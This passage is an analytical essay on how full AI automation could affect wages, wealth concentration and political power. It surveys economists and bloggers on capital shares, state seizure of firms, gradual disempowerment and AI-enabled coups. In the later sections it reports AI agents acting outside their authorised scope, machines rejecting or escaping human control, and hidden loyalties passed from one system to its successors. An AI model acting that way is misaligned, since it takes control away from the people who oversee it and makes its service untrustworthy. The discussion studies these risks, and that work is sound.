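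The principle of comparative advantage is sound, but it does not determine how much people would earn. Suppose a machine can write 100 reports or cook 20 meals in an hour, while a person can write one report or cook one meal. The machine could write five reports in the time it takes to cook a meal, while the person could write only one, so it makes sense for her to cook. The machine's owner will give her up to five reports for a meal, because beyond that he would do better to have the machine cook. The machine writes five reports in three minutes. If it rents for $10 an hour, that time is worth 50 cents, which is the most she can earn for an hour of cooking.

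Restrepo explains why owners with a very large stock of machines wouldn't leave cooking to people. If the machines wrote ever more reports while a fixed number of people cooked a fixed number of meals, the economy would become badly unbalanced, so owners would set some machines to cook. With machines doing both jobs, the price of a meal would be five reports. The cook would receive the whole gain from the trade, but that gain would still be only 50 cents.

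In *Dos Capital*, Zvi quotes a comment by Paul Crowley, who asks why anyone would employ him if AI could do everything he does, better and faster, for less than he spends on food. Comparative advantage implies that someone still would, but at a wage too low to cover his food, so he could not live on it without another source of income.

Employing a person might be worth even less than that. In his conversation with Imas and Trammell, Patel pointed out that a production line built for AI could run thousands of times faster than a person thinks, and its machines could exchange messages that no person could read. Trammell agreed that one slow or unreliable human step could lower the quality of the finished product. If checking the cook's meals took more than three minutes of machine time, her employer would lose money even if she worked for free.

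Compute has become more plentiful, but it hasn't simply become cheaper. Patel noted that Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip, costs more to rent now than it did three years ago because better models can put it to more valuable uses. This helps the workers' side, because owners who can earn more from an hour of machine time will pay more to a person who saves them an hour of it.

Workers would be in a much stronger position if machines couldn't do some essential task at any price. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) alters Restrepo's model so that only humans can do one necessary kind of physical work. If the elasticity of substitution (σ) between physical and mental work is 1, and physical work has a weight of 30%, workers keep 30% of national income however much compute there is, and their pay grows with the economy. One such job is enough to change the result, as long as enough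 people can do it. The bleak forecast for wages therefore depends on full automation, and workers might fare very differently if machines could do only 99% of tasks.

### Whether people would pay for people

Some work may remain human because customers want a person to do it. Alex Imas calls this the relational sector, and told Patel that ballerinas are a misleading example of it. A doctor spends much of her day on insurance forms and calls to drug companies. Machines might take over that work and the diagnosis too, but she would still have a job if patients would pay extra to hear the result from a person who could comfort them.

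Imas has some evidence from an experiment in which he and his colleagues asked people to bid real money for an art print, telling some that a person had made it and others that AI had. When only one copy existed, people valued the human print much more highly. When there were 500 copies, the price of the human print fell sharply, but the price of the AI print stayed the same. Imas thinks buyers of the single human print felt a connection with the artist, which a long print run weakened.

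The experiment shows that people will pay a premium for human work, at least for art. But the labour share depends on how much of their income they would spend on it if they were many times richer, which the experiment can't show. The experiment also suggests that a human product may lose much of its premium when it reaches a mass market, so the sector may need many workers who each serve a few customers.

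Restrepo doubts that the human touch would keep patients choosing human doctors and therapists over AI. He asks whether a parent would keep a sick child from a far better AI doctor because it lacked human warmth, or whether an anxious patient would insist on a human therapist when an AI as skilled as the world's best was available at any hour. In his model, enough extra compute can make up for the missing human element, though that compute may cost too much to be worth using.

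Restrepo thinks that much of today's work "may never be automated" because growth doesn't depend on it, Fortune (2026) reported. He calls this work "supplementary" and includes hospitality, design and literature. But owners leave it to people because it isn't worth the compute, which remains true only while people cost less than machines. These workers may therefore keep their jobs without ever getting a rise.

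Korinek and Suh are more hopeful. They argue that if society reserves enough "nostalgic jobs" for people, such as those of priests and judges, labour can stay scarce and wages can keep growing even after machines can do everything. The number of reserved jobs matters, because keeping human judges in the courts would do little for several million truck drivers.

The outcome depends mainly on how people would spend their extra income. Patel suggested that money would leave the human economy, because a barista would spend some of her wages on machine-made goods but the machines would never buy a coffee. He also recognized that trillions of robots need not cost more in total than a few billion people, as a simpler version of the argument assumes. The number of transistors in the world has risen at least a trillion-fold, yet the share of the economy spent on computing has fallen, because their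 price fell faster than their number rose. If people tired of robot-made goods quickly enough, most spending could go to services provided by humans.

Trammell answers that machines will also make new things to buy. A Mongolian economist centuries ago might have predicted that, once horses, yurts and yogurt became plentiful, people would spend nearly all their money on singers. Instead, people invented cars, films and antibiotics, and the share of income that goes to singers stayed negligible. Trammell thinks a similar outcome is most likely with AI, though he says it could go either way. This history supports his claim about new goods, but it is weaker evidence about wages, because making the cars and films also required human workers.

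### How far the owners' share could rise

Albrecht (2026), in *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, accepts that AI could raise capital's share of income considerably, but disputes that the share would therefore reach 100%. It might rise from 30% to 70% and stop. He says labour's share would vanish only if machines were perfect substitutes for people or if capital grew without limit relative to labour.

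The difference matters a great deal to workers. If they kept 30% of national income, a large working class would still have income to spend, save and bargain with, and a government could still raise money by taxing pay. Albrecht expects the economy to stay in this condition for a long time, even if it eventually leaves it.

Albrecht regards perfect substitution as an extreme case, since a σ of 2 or even 10 is nowhere near infinity. That is right if σ is a fixed property of the economy, but in Korinek and Suh's model it changes as machines learn more tasks. Even when the tasks are strong complements, as in the example with ten units of capital, a machine and a worker become perfect substitutes once either can do every task. Full automation would therefore produce the case Albrecht finds improbable, so the disagreement is about whether full automation will come.

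Albrecht's second point is that people keep investing in new capital only if the return makes up for waiting and for the loss in value of what they buy. Rapid progress raises the return they need, because last year's chips lose value when better ones appear. If AI equipment loses 30% of its value a year and savers want another 3% for waiting, new machines have to earn 33% a year. If the return falls below that as more machines are added, accumulation stops.

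Self-replicating industry could clear that hurdle easily for a time. AI Frontiers estimates that a physical economy that needs no workers could reproduce itself within a year, which would mean a gross return of about 100%. Trammell and Patel also expect interest rates many times higher than 5% in an automated economy. Eventually land, energy or materials would run short and the return would fall, as Albrecht says.

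Albrecht's model, though, includes only two kinds of income, so whatever doesn't go to the owners of capital goes to workers. If scarce land limited the growth of capital, landowners would collect much of that remaining income. Workers would gain from such a limit only if labour were the scarce input. His argument is therefore a good reason to doubt that the owners of robots would end up with everything, but a weaker reason to think that workers wouldn't lose.

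### What money could buy

Today, a rich person who wants results has to find talented people, who are often hard to recognise and hire. The Intelligence Curse, a series of essays on the political effects of AI, argues that this gives people without money a way to rise. Investors pay high prices for a stake in a start-up because they are betting that its few founders will achieve more than other people could with much more money. The best scientists, artists and founders also tend to care about their work for its own sake, so money can't easily redirect them.

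If AI could replace talented researchers and founders, money would buy ability directly. A company could run a thousand copies of an AI that did brilliant research, rather than having to spot promising young researchers and persuade them to work on its projects. An investment fund could start hundreds of AI-run companies without having to find founders.

Full automation would remove the main way people born without wealth acquire it. A nurse's daughter can now hope to make a fortune by starting a company or making a discovery. If AI could do all the work, her ideas and effort would add nothing that an investor couldn't get by renting AI. The Intelligence Curse predicts that politics will be among the least affected routes to influence, since voters will probably want human politicians, but candidates with more money might still have better AI.

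At present, AI has the opposite effect for some people. The Intelligence Curse acknowledges that AI has made it easier to start a company, because a small team can do work that used to need many employees. This could last as long as founders' judgment about what to build is valuable and money can't buy it elsewhere, which would change only when AI became better at that judgment too.

If every investor could buy the same ability, such as that of a brilliant researcher, none would gain an edge over the others, and competition might pass much of the benefit on to customers. Investors would still have an advantage over people who had no money to invest.

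Trammell and Patel add that when a young company grows quickly today, its founders and early staff take part of the gain, which limits how much goes to people who were already rich. If AI systems did their work, investors would get that part too. Most people would also have no wages to save from, so a child's prospects would depend on how much her parents owned and how much of it they passed on.

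The same would be true of countries. Poor countries have tended to grow faster than rich ones over the past 75 years, because importing equipment and know-how made their workers much more productive. If production no longer needed workers, a large population would no longer attract investors, and incomes would stay roughly in proportion to the capital each country had at the start. Oil or minerals would help a few countries, but foreigners own much of that wealth. In South Africa, they own about half of the capital in natural resources, according to Trammell and Patel.

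### How fortunes would pull apart

Some owners would gain more than others, depending on how much they save. Imagine two families with equal fortunes that both earn a return of 10% a year. One saves 80% of that return, so its fortune grows by 8% a year. The other saves 40%, so its fortune grows by 4%. After 50 years, the first fortune has grown 47-fold and the second sevenfold, making the first 6.6 times as large. If the return were 30% and the families saved the same shares, the first fortune would be about 160 times as large as the second after 50 years.

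In the past, growth in capital would have run into a shortage of workers, which lowers returns and raises wages. Under full automation, it could continue for as long as returns stayed high. This would matter even if not everyone were greedy, because the few who saved most would eventually own most of the capital, and their wishes would shape what the economy produced.

Imas doubts that many people would behave this way. The industrialists of the past wanted admiration as well as money, and built libraries. Most people also get less and less from each extra dollar. Patel replied that some very rich people already prefer to let their wealth grow. Mark Zuckerberg, for example, hires martial arts instructors but keeps most of his fortune in Meta shares. Imas had no answer to the claim that a few exceptions would be enough.

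Such people don't own everything already, according to Trammell and Patel, because they die and their heirs squander the money or a foundation gives it away. Before index funds existed, it was also hard to own a share of the whole economy, and families that didn't invest in the few companies responsible for most of its growth fell behind. Longer lives, AI advisers and trusts that restrict spending could remove these obstacles. This is the most speculative part of the argument, because it requires people or institutions to follow the same policy for generations.

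Investors also have to take the right amount of risk. A bet that is equally likely to double their money or cut it by 60% gains 20% on average. But one win and one loss leave only 80 cents of every dollar, so anyone who keeps betting everything will almost certainly be ruined. Trammell and Patel point to the Kelly rule, a formula for how much to risk for the fastest long-run growth. If everyone saved at the same rate and had the same opportunities, those who followed the rule most closely would end up with nearly all the wealth.

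One family can be much wealthier than another for a long time before it lives better. The thrifty family in the example spends 2% of its fortune each year and the other spends 6%, so the thrifty family at first spends only a third as much. Its spending doesn't overtake the other's for 29 years. This supports a point Zvi attributes to the economist Tom Holden, that inequality in what people consume matters more than inequality in what they own. Trammell and Patel worry about ownership because it also brings power.

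### Which owners would gain

People own very different kinds of capital, and many people would gain little from automation. A quarter of Americans have no wealth or owe more than they own. Property, usually a home, makes up about half the assets of the poorer half of Americans. A modest house near a city is valuable mainly because it is close to people and jobs, and it doesn't help build robots. An heiress with shares and office buildings might likewise see her shares soar while her offices stood empty.

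Ownership of company shares is much more concentrated than ownership of homes. The wealthiest 1% of American households own 54% of the publicly traded shares that households hold, and the poorer half own 1%. The Gini coefficient measures inequality on a scale from 0, when everyone has the same amount, to 1, when one person has everything. In the United States, it is 0.42 for income before redistribution, 0.75 for wealth and, by Trammell and Patel's estimate, over 0.9 for publicly traded shares. They suggest that the coefficient for income could reach 0.95 under full automation, even if everyone then saved at the same rate and earned the same return. The highest national figure on record for income is 0.63, in South Africa in 2014.

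Unequal access to private companies could widen the gap further. Sovereign wealth funds can invest directly in most AI start-ups, but ordinary savers can't do the same with their pensions. Private firms held 8% of American corporate capital in 2000 and hold 19% today. Trammell and Patel link the rise to the growing importance of assets that outsiders find hard to value, such as secret technology. Only large investors can afford to pay experts to examine a company. In a very unequal world, companies would also have less reason to go public, since ordinary savers would have little money to invest.

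Trammell sounded less worried about this when he spoke to Patel later in 2026. He said that well under a fifth of the value of companies above a very small size was privately held, and that OpenAI and Anthropic seemed likely to go public soon. AI might also make the paperwork cheaper. He guessed that investing in the whole economy would keep getting easier, despite the recent setback.

Owners of AI companies may not be the main winners. Imas contrasted electricity, where most of the benefit went to users, with social media, where the platforms kept much of it. If freely available AI models stayed six to nine months behind the best ones, companies of every kind could use them, and investors in ordinary index funds would get much of the gain. That would help anyone with savings, but not the quarter of Americans who have none.

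This argument assumes that today's owners will still be owners in fifty years. Zvi lists the premises that Trammell and Patel leave unstated, including that people, not AI systems, keep holding most of the capital, that they can still make sensible decisions about it, and that everyone respects property claims of any size indefinitely. A fortune with a 2% chance each year of being lost to seizure, fraud or a change of regime would have only a 36% chance of lasting fifty years, however carefully its owners saved. The models of wages, saving and returns don't explain why anyone would keep enforcing property claims.

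## The case that the wealthy lose power too

In *No-One Escapes the Permanent Underclass*, the blogger Fernando Borretti argues that after full automation, nobody with real power would have a reason to keep enforcing property claims. Workers would lose power first, then the wealthy, and finally the officials who had dispossessed the wealthy.

### From workers to owners to officials

Borretti asks what would follow if full automation came, without trying to prove that it will. In his scenario, firms first replace their workers. The economy would still have customers, because the state could tax the machines' output and pay welfare to people, who would spend it on food and rent. The state would also buy things, such as missiles, from AI-run companies.

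Machines would then do the work, the state would keep the peace and enforce property rights, and a small group of shareholders would have nothing to do. The old aristocracy supplied army officers and today's rich run companies, but machines could do both jobs. In a war for survival, the state would want the shareholders' factories and aircraft. If they went to court, it would arrest them and take what it needed. Borretti imagines generals and members of Congress replacing the board of Raytheon, an American arms maker, while its AI chief executive continues to build missiles.

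In the third step, machines take over military decisions from generals. People need sleep and have only a fraction of the machines' knowledge, and an AI system could organise a counter-attack before anyone had woken the president. States that left such decisions to machines would defeat states that didn't. Officials might keep their titles, but they would only choose from options that machines had drawn up.

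The AI policy researcher Seb Krier, in a comment Zvi quotes, warns that forecasts about a world of superhuman AI rest on many assumptions, any of which could change the result. If each of Borretti's three steps had a 70% chance of following from the one before, all three would happen only about a third of the time. But the wealthy could lose power without all three steps happening. Officials might seize their assets and stay in charge, or machines might take over the government while shareholders kept their shares.

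### Why seizing companies might not ruin them

Countries that respect property have generally become richer than countries that confiscate it, which gives governments a selfish reason to leave owners alone. Borretti replies that this is true only because people create the wealth, and people work less, hide their money or emigrate if they expect the state to take what they make. An AI system that obeyed whoever legally owned it would keep working after the state seized it. He compares such systems to bees, which get back to work after someone takes their honey.

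The comparison explains why existing factories would keep running. It is less convincing about new ones, because somebody has to decide whether the next billion dollars goes into chips, medicines or houses. Zvi similarly argues that under heavy wealth taxes the robots might work just as hard, but towards different ends, because different people or machines would direct them. A government with very capable AI planners might choose well. Borretti's argument also needs that assumption for the state to prosper after the seizure, rather than just get through a war.

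The reply also holds only once automation is complete. If a chip factory still depended on a few hundred engineers, a government that seized it could lose them, and the last people machines couldn't replace would be extremely valuable. Owners would therefore have some protection as long as any essential workers remained. After that, a seizure would hurt owners more than it does now, because they couldn't go back to earning a wage, as a surgeon who loses her savings can today.

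Governments would also have an easier way to get money than seizing companies. If high taxes did little damage to output, a state could take 90% of profits and let the shareholders keep their shares. If profits were a hundred times what they are today, those shareholders would still receive ten times as much as they do now. The best reason for outright seizure is therefore control in an emergency, which is why Borretti's example is a war. During the Second World War, the American government had car makers build bombers, and the shareholders kept their companies. But the government needed the companies' managers and workers, so that precedent is weak evidence of what a government that needed neither would do.

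### Who could stop the state

The rich might prevent a seizure by controlling the government or its machines. Borretti calls this the crux of the disagreement, but thinks the rich have much less political power than people suppose. They have no armies. States don't let companies own nuclear weapons or fighter jets, and he expects states to keep autonomous weapons to themselves too. The investor Paul Graham is less sure. In a remark that Zvi quotes, Graham says he used to be able to claim that technology billionaires didn't turn their money into political power, but some now do.

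The political influence of the wealthy works through voters, journalists and officials, so it might disappear along with the need for human cooperation. Control over the machines would last longer. If the state's weapons ran on a private company's AI, it would matter a great deal whose orders the AI followed when the two disagreed. In *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World*, the blogger Scott Alexander notes that the company and the government would each always have an interest in telling the AI to follow them. He wonders whether anyone is asking the American government to check how companies have instructed their models, in writing, to handle such conflicts. He thinks a polite letter from the White House could get those instructions changed now.

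Bullock (2025) draws on the economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson's idea that free societies occupy a narrow corridor between a state that is too strong and one that is too weak. Advanced AI could produce a "despotic Leviathan" with far greater powers of surveillance and control, or an "absent Leviathan" that has lost its authority to private groups with their own AI. Borretti's second step considers only the strong state. A weak state would suit the people who control the leading systems, but not an heiress with ordinary shares, because the courts that protect her would also be weak.

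### Rivalry between states

Borretti's third step depends on speed, which matters much more for some decisions than for others. An air-defence system may have seconds to react, whereas a government can take weeks to decide whether to accept a peace offer. Borretti compares the advantage of delegating to machines with the advantage an army with radio and satellites has over one that relies on bicycle messengers. But radio made generals more powerful. The comparison supports letting machines conduct a battle, but a further argument is needed to show that officials would stop choosing what to fight for.

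He also considers the objection that democracies have outcompeted autocracies, which might suggest that governments that include people would do better. He answers that all the past rivals were human, and that a democracy of great apes would lose to an autocracy of people because the difference in intelligence would matter more than the difference in government. But a state whose leaders chose the aims and left the rest to machines could have machines as intelligent as any rival's. It would be at a disadvantage only where the delay in waiting for its leaders mattered.

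Tom Davidson, who also worked on the explosive-growth models, doubts that the people at the top would let competition push them out. In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, which he calls very rough notes, he points out that only a few countries and companies matter, and that dozens of people control them. If they had solved alignment, truthful AI advisers could warn them before they lost power. They would also deal with one another repeatedly, so they could punish cheating, which would make cooperation easier to sustain. At worst, they could sit in a bunker while their machines competed, and afterwards control whatever the machines had won. He guesses that everyone losing power despite solved alignment is a tenth as likely as either an extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe from misaligned AI.

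A treaty to keep people in charge would be hard to verify. Inspectors can count missiles, but they would struggle to tell whether a president who signed an AI's plan had really made the decision or was just going through a formality. The parties would also have to agree on how to divide the gains from restraint.

An early lead in automating industry might put one country so far ahead that rivalry ended without a treaty. Its officials could then take more time over decisions. The third step may therefore be weakest in the fastest take-offs, which would also leave owners the least time to protect themselves.

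### Obedient machines and resentful ones

In Borretti's essay, an AI chief executive accepts a new board of generals and obeys it. Borretti later argues that a superhuman machine would not obey. It would see its built-in obligations to people as a person with severe obsessive-compulsive disorder sees compulsions, as an injury to repair, and it would have reason to blame its makers. A machine that rejected its obligations to shareholders could also reject its obligations to generals, so the state could not count on the factories it had seized.

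Both claims could be true if machines obeyed long enough for the state to take the factories and rebelled later. But evidence that AI systems reliably follow orders makes the seizure more plausible and the revolt less plausible.

| Whom the strongest systems obey | Owners | Controllers | Officials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whoever has legal title | Safe unless the law changes | Answer to shareholders | Can change the law |
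| The company that made them | Depend on the controllers | Safe | Exposed |
| The state | Depend on the officials | Exposed | Safe unless rivalry pushes them aside |
| Nobody | Exposed | Exposed | Exposed |

Borretti's essay moves from the third row to the fourth. The comparison with a compulsion is a weak reason for the move, because it assumes that the machine has other wishes that its obligations frustrate. If training had given it the aim of serving people, it would have no reason to want that aim removed. Nobody yet knows how to ensure that training does this, and in 2026 AI agents at leading laboratories acted outside the scope their developers had authorised. A machine with slightly wrong aims could disobey without resentment and be just as dangerous to its owners as a resentful one.

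Borretti adds that even perfect alignment would leave people at the mercy of machines that could exterminate them at any time. Airline passengers are at a pilot's mercy too, but the airline can replace the pilot. People would have delegated their power rather than lost it if they could still change what the machines did.

### What happened to the landed aristocracy

The AI researcher Beren Millidge thinks that owners of capital could lose their dominance even if nobody broke the law or seized their property. He cites the landed aristocracy, which owned most of the capital and controlled politics before the Industrial Revolution. Within one or two centuries, landowners had become a minor force at best, even though they had seemed perfectly placed to own the new economy, whose factories, canals and railways needed huge investments.

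Landowners lost power partly because capital changed its form. Owning farmland didn't give anyone a steel mill, and landowners couldn't simply buy a share of every new business. Many industrialists began with a small loan and one factory or mine, then reinvested the profits, so outsiders had little chance to buy in. Landlords knew what a field would yield, so they had been able to charge farmers nearly everything it produced beyond what the farmers needed to live on. They had no such knowledge of factories, and a manufacturer who rented a site could keep much of the gain. Investors in AI companies might know even less about what the machines are doing.

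Millidge concludes that existing owners' share of the economy must shrink over time unless they capture all the value of new growth. How fast it shrinks depends on how much of the new wealth goes to newcomers. Suppose, for illustration, that the economy grows tenfold in each round and existing owners get half of the new wealth, while newcomers get the rest and count as existing owners in the next round. After five rounds, the original owners hold only 5% of the economy, but the economy is 100,000 times as large, so they are about 5,000 times as rich as when they started. If newcomers got only 1% of the new wealth in each round, the original owners would still hold 96% of the economy after five rounds.

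The newcomers in the Industrial Revolution were people. For humanity to lose its share, AI systems would have to keep some of what they earned. Davidson sees no reason why competition would lead to this, since an owner could let her AI invest unsupervised and still keep the profits. Even if AI systems earned wages, their pay might fall to the cost of running them because more of them could easily be made, and governments could tax anything above that. Unless AI systems can own property, Millidge's argument is mainly about some people overtaking others.

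Historians' accounts of Britain suggest that his summary overstates the landowners' decline. David Cannadine's *The Decline and Fall of the British Aristocracy* begins around 1880, about a century after the first factories, when landed families were still at the top of British wealth and politics. Cheap grain from overseas then cut their rents, and in 1911 Parliament ended the House of Lords' power to veto most laws. Even so, Guy Shrubsole estimated in *Who Owns England?* (2019) that the aristocracy and gentry still own about 30% of England. Families with land where cities grew, such as the Grosvenors in central London, became very rich.

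These facts don't show what happened to a typical family. A reader of the essay's forum version, *Capital ownership will not prevent human disempowerment*, asked for statistics on how many aristocrats met each fate. Landed property as an institution has lasted. According to openDemocracy, many of a landowner's powers were originally administrative, because landownership used to be part of government. These powers turned into private rights over several centuries, largely by accident, and owners kept them after they had stopped doing the administrative work.

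The precedent therefore suggests that the wealthy would lose relative wealth and, much later, political power, but would not become poor. With AI this could happen much faster, since a century of change at ten times the pace would take ten years. Aristocrats also gave way to manufacturers, and to workers whom the state needed as taxpayers and soldiers. Under full automation, no large class of people would become newly useful, so only the machines and whoever directed them could take the owners' place.

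### Institutions that stop needing people

People keep institutions on their side through votes and purchases, but *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that it matters more that economies, states and cultures can't function without human work. Even a dictator needs guards, who might refuse to fire. People rarely notice this protection because no society has ever been without it. If machines replaced the guards, clerks and investors, people could lose their influence without any AI system plotting against them.

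Competition would drive the change. A company that waited for a person to approve every investment would lose business to one that didn't, and a country that insisted on human administrators might fall behind its rivals. Kulveit and colleagues expect pressure in one area to weaken resistance in the others, because companies that profit from replacing people can use the profits to influence laws and public opinion. Remedies could also shift the problem elsewhere. If the state supported everyone out of taxes on AI, people would depend entirely on the state instead of on employers.

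The paper distinguishes two degrees of loss. In relative disempowerment, people stay comfortable or even become rich, but direct a shrinking share of the economy. The paper compares their position to that of many Indigenous cultures in North America, which have better means of expression than ever but little influence over the states around them. In absolute disempowerment, people struggle to get food and energy because AI-run businesses outbid them for land and electricity or let the supply chains people need fall into disrepair. Shareholders could be among the first whose decisions stop mattering, though they would be among the last to go hungry.

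Shareholders have limited control even now. Millidge points out that managers know their company far better than investors do and care more about it, so investors can do little beyond stopping the worst abuses. AI managers would think faster, coordinate more easily and work in industries that their investors barely understood. An heiress might vote at every annual meeting, but base her votes on a report written by the company's AI. She would be like a rich child whose trustee manages her money, except that she would not gain control of it when she reached a certain age.

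Davidson accepts that most people could lose power in this way, but not that everyone would. If machines own nothing, all income goes to human owners of capital, and those owners can use AI advisers. He thinks power would end up with a few owners, executives and officials, unless the AI systems are misaligned. He also expects a slow loss to be easier to fix than a sudden one, because people could see it happening and respond.

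Formal authority doesn't guarantee real control. British officials still collect taxes in the king's name, but the king doesn't set the rates or decide how to spend the money. The officials serve an institution, and AI systems might likewise be aligned with a ministry or a company and its rules, which could leave the person at the top as ceremonial as the king. But English kings lost their power through open conflict rather than a drift that nobody noticed. Parliament fought a civil war against Charles I and executed him, and James II fled abroad.

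Jedlička (2026) argues more broadly in *Why do we need social singularity?* that gradual scenarios like these include plenty of feedback that makes matters worse but almost none that slows the process down, as if societies would slide towards disaster without organised opposition. People also act on what they expect. A healthy bank can fail because its customers believe it will, and the expectation of superhuman AI might likewise set off a major social conflict before the technology arrives.

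Anticipating the effects of full automation could help or hurt the wealthy. Owners who expected to lose their property could press for legal protection while governments still needed them. Workers who expected to become useless could strike, or vote to confiscate fortunes, while they still had the power. The wealthy might therefore face the most danger well before full automation.

Zvi, in *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, still considers gradual disempowerment the default outcome, even if developers learn to align AI with its users. People would choose to hand over power a little at a time because each step would help them. Davidson describes a version he finds more convincing than he expected. In it, about twenty leading AI companies compete in several rival blocs, and slightly misaligned systems give their users an advantage. People come to see nothing wrong with letting an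 AI system sometimes pursue its own preferences, and they prefer advisers that play down the long-term downsides. Prudent investors keep some control for a while, but they are a shrinking minority.

### Whether law would outlast usefulness

Courts already protect the property of many people whose work nobody needs, such as a retired teacher's pension or a child's inheritance. This is evidence that people don't have to be useful to own things. But the judges and voters who uphold the pension have parents and expect to be old themselves one day, which gives them a reason to sympathise that machines wouldn't have.

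In *Seb Krier*, a text reproduced on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, Krier (2026) argues that political rules and institutions will matter more with AI than they do now. Bloat and inefficiency currently limit how far anyone can impose their wishes. If AI removed those limits, society would have to rely more on the separation of powers, free speech and constitutional safeguards to restrain power. He wants people to use AI to improve these institutions, and says it could help both officials and the people they represent. A local councillor might have a thousand AI agents, but residents would have better tools for holding her to account.

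Borretti thinks the law reflects who is useful, whereas Krier thinks people can strengthen it in advance. Krier's view gives owners a reason to support checks on the state, since independent courts and a free press make it harder for a government to seize their property. But it doesn't show that those checks would survive once machines staffed the police. In *Extinction-level capitalism*, Butterick fears that AI could gradually corrode liberal democracy, even while working as intended, by further concentrating capital.

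*Liberalism Forever* (2026) is more optimistic. It argues that people who write about the far future have neglected many of the classic arguments for markets and democracy, and that bad futures look less likely once economics, political science and law are taken seriously. It presents this conclusion as uncertain and warns against complacency. Some of the classic arguments, such as the case for dividing power so that no one can abuse it, should still apply in a world of machines. Full automation would weaken the ones about giving people a reason to work and invest.

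AI systems might uphold property rights themselves. If developers trained them to follow the law, a company's AI could refuse orders from a general who had no legal right to give them. That would protect shareholders from a coup, but if a parliament changed the law to take their property, the same AI would help carry out the new law.

Alexander thinks democracy is a likely way for the great fortunes to end. He was answering *By default capital will matter more than ever after AGI*, which argues that labour-replacing AI would make existing powers more effective and entrenched. He argues that voters now tolerate large fortunes partly because capitalism drives growth. They might be less generous to immortal, unemployed plutocrats, and high enough taxes would eventually make everyone equal. Well-aligned superhuman systems might also level out inequality on their own initiative, but Alexander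 is less hopeful about that because companies or governments would have to let the machines use their own moral judgement.

Zvi goes further and doubts that human property claims would mean much to superhuman machines. He quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, who compares relying on them to writing "I OWN YOU" on an index card and waving it at the sea. Zvi also sees a dilemma over whether AI systems should own property. They would find it hard to do business without it, but if they had it, they would earn the best returns and end up with nearly all the capital, even if they respected everyone else's property. He adds that groups with great wealth and little power have often had their wealth taken, and that AI systems could agree to respect one another's property but not ours.

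Some people favour property rights for machines because owning property would give machines a stake in the legal system. A machine that relied on the courts to protect its assets would have some reason not to undermine those courts. But this would protect human owners only if machines could not tell human claims apart from their own, and they could make that distinction as easily as past governments have singled out foreigners or minorities. At best, human owners under this arrangement would have a secure but shrinking share.

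Trammell and Patel's claim about fortunes is conditional on people keeping their property, so none of this refutes it, and Zvi agrees that it follows from their assumptions. But their model can't be used as evidence that people will keep their property, because it assumes they will.

### Wealth, power and safety

Owners of ordinary assets would probably fall behind whoever owned the new industries, as landowners did, though they could become much richer in absolute terms. The argument that people as a whole would lose their share to machines is weaker, and depends on machines being able to keep property. It would be much stronger if a country gave AI systems the right to own companies. Millidge's comparison would seem less apt if most of the profits from AI kept going to listed companies, whose shares ordinary investors can buy.

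The argument that the wealthy lose power is stronger, because they could lose it without anyone seizing it. Shareholders already leave most decisions to managers, and AI managers would be harder to supervise. Controllers and officials are better placed to keep power, since they can choose whose orders the systems follow. Kulveit and colleagues propose measuring what fraction of major corporate decisions AI mostly makes, and how much money it spends without supervision. Another useful measure would be how often boards and ministers overrule their systems, and whether those who do so fall behind. If they don't fall far behind, that would support Davidson's doubts about the competitive pressure.

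Physical danger is a separate risk from losing property. A state that took an heiress's shares would gain nothing by killing her, and could support her at trivial cost. The serious threat to her life comes from war or from machines that nobody controls, and her wealth would not protect her from either. She would therefore learn more about her safety from tests of whether more capable AI systems still accept correction when it conflicts with their goals than from any forecast of property law. The most useful evidence about the risk of seizure would come from a government taking over a business that AI already ran. If output and new investment both held up, the economic argument for leaving owners alone would be much weaker.

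## The case that a small group takes control

Those who direct the strongest AI systems and those who command the state are best placed to take an heiress's shares. The Oxford economist Jean-Paul Carvalho argues in *The Political-Economic Risks of AI* (2025) that the debate over whether people can control AI neglects the older problem of who controls the people who control AI.

If a small group did take over, the head of an AI laboratory, a president or a general might end up with more power than anyone before, while an heiress with ordinary shares would depend on that person's goodwill as much as a nurse would. Rose Hadshar argues in *Extreme power concentration*, an article for the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, that almost everyone has an interest in preventing this, including most of the people who are powerful today, because they could lose out to their rivals.

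Owners might stay rich under a small ruling group, but only for as long as it suited that group. In Russia, for example, the authorities arrested Mikhail Khodorkovsky in 2003, when he was the country's richest man. He spent ten years in prison, and a state company acquired most of his oil business. Other Russian billionaires kept their fortunes by staying out of politics.

Owning part of the company that took control wouldn't necessarily help. Mark Zuckerberg holds a majority of the votes at Meta with a minority of its shares, so other investors can profit from the company but can't outvote him.

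### Rulers need people who can refuse

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* points out that a dictator's supporters can desert or overthrow him, as well as refuse orders. In August 1991, the heads of the Soviet army, police and KGB tried to take over the government. The coup collapsed within three days, after elite troops refused to storm the Russian parliament building.

Big projects have needed many people. Hadshar notes that the Manhattan Project employed 130,000 people at its peak and that Amazon needs 1.5 million to run. The leaders of such organisations have to persuade staff that their work is good, or at least acceptable.

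Suppose a plot needs 1,000 people, and each has a 1% chance of exposing it. The chance that nobody exposes it is about 1 in 23,000. If the plot needs only ten people, that chance rises to about 90%. Real people don't decide independently, since a soldier is more likely to refuse an order when others do, but a smaller plot is still much easier to keep secret.

AI labour could shrink the number of people who must cooperate in a takeover from a thousand to ten. A thousand copies of one model with the same instructions would probably all obey or all refuse, and the people who trained the model and wrote its instructions would largely have decided which in advance.

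### Three routes to control

*AI-enabled coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) describes three routes by which a small group could use AI to seize power. In one, a leader fills an institution with AI systems loyal to him personally. A president might do this in an army or a ministry, and a chief executive in a company. The leader already has formal authority, so the danger comes from systems that put his orders above the law. Outsiders have a fair chance of preventing this, because an army has to buy and install the systems, and a legislature could insist on seeing their instructions before that happens.

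Hidden loyalties would be harder to catch. An AI system might appear to serve its users while secretly favouring the person who set it up to do so. Hadshar thinks this may become possible as AI advances. Because AI systems help to build their successors, one disloyal system could pass its loyalty on to later ones, including any a government buys. Testing might not reveal the hidden loyalty, especially if the testers' own systems were much weaker.

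The remaining route is exclusive access to the strongest systems, which AI companies use internally before, or instead of, releasing them. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) describes a hypothetical executive and a few trusted researchers who get unrestricted use of their company's next system. Without oversight, they could start using it for their own ends before anyone outside knew what it could do.

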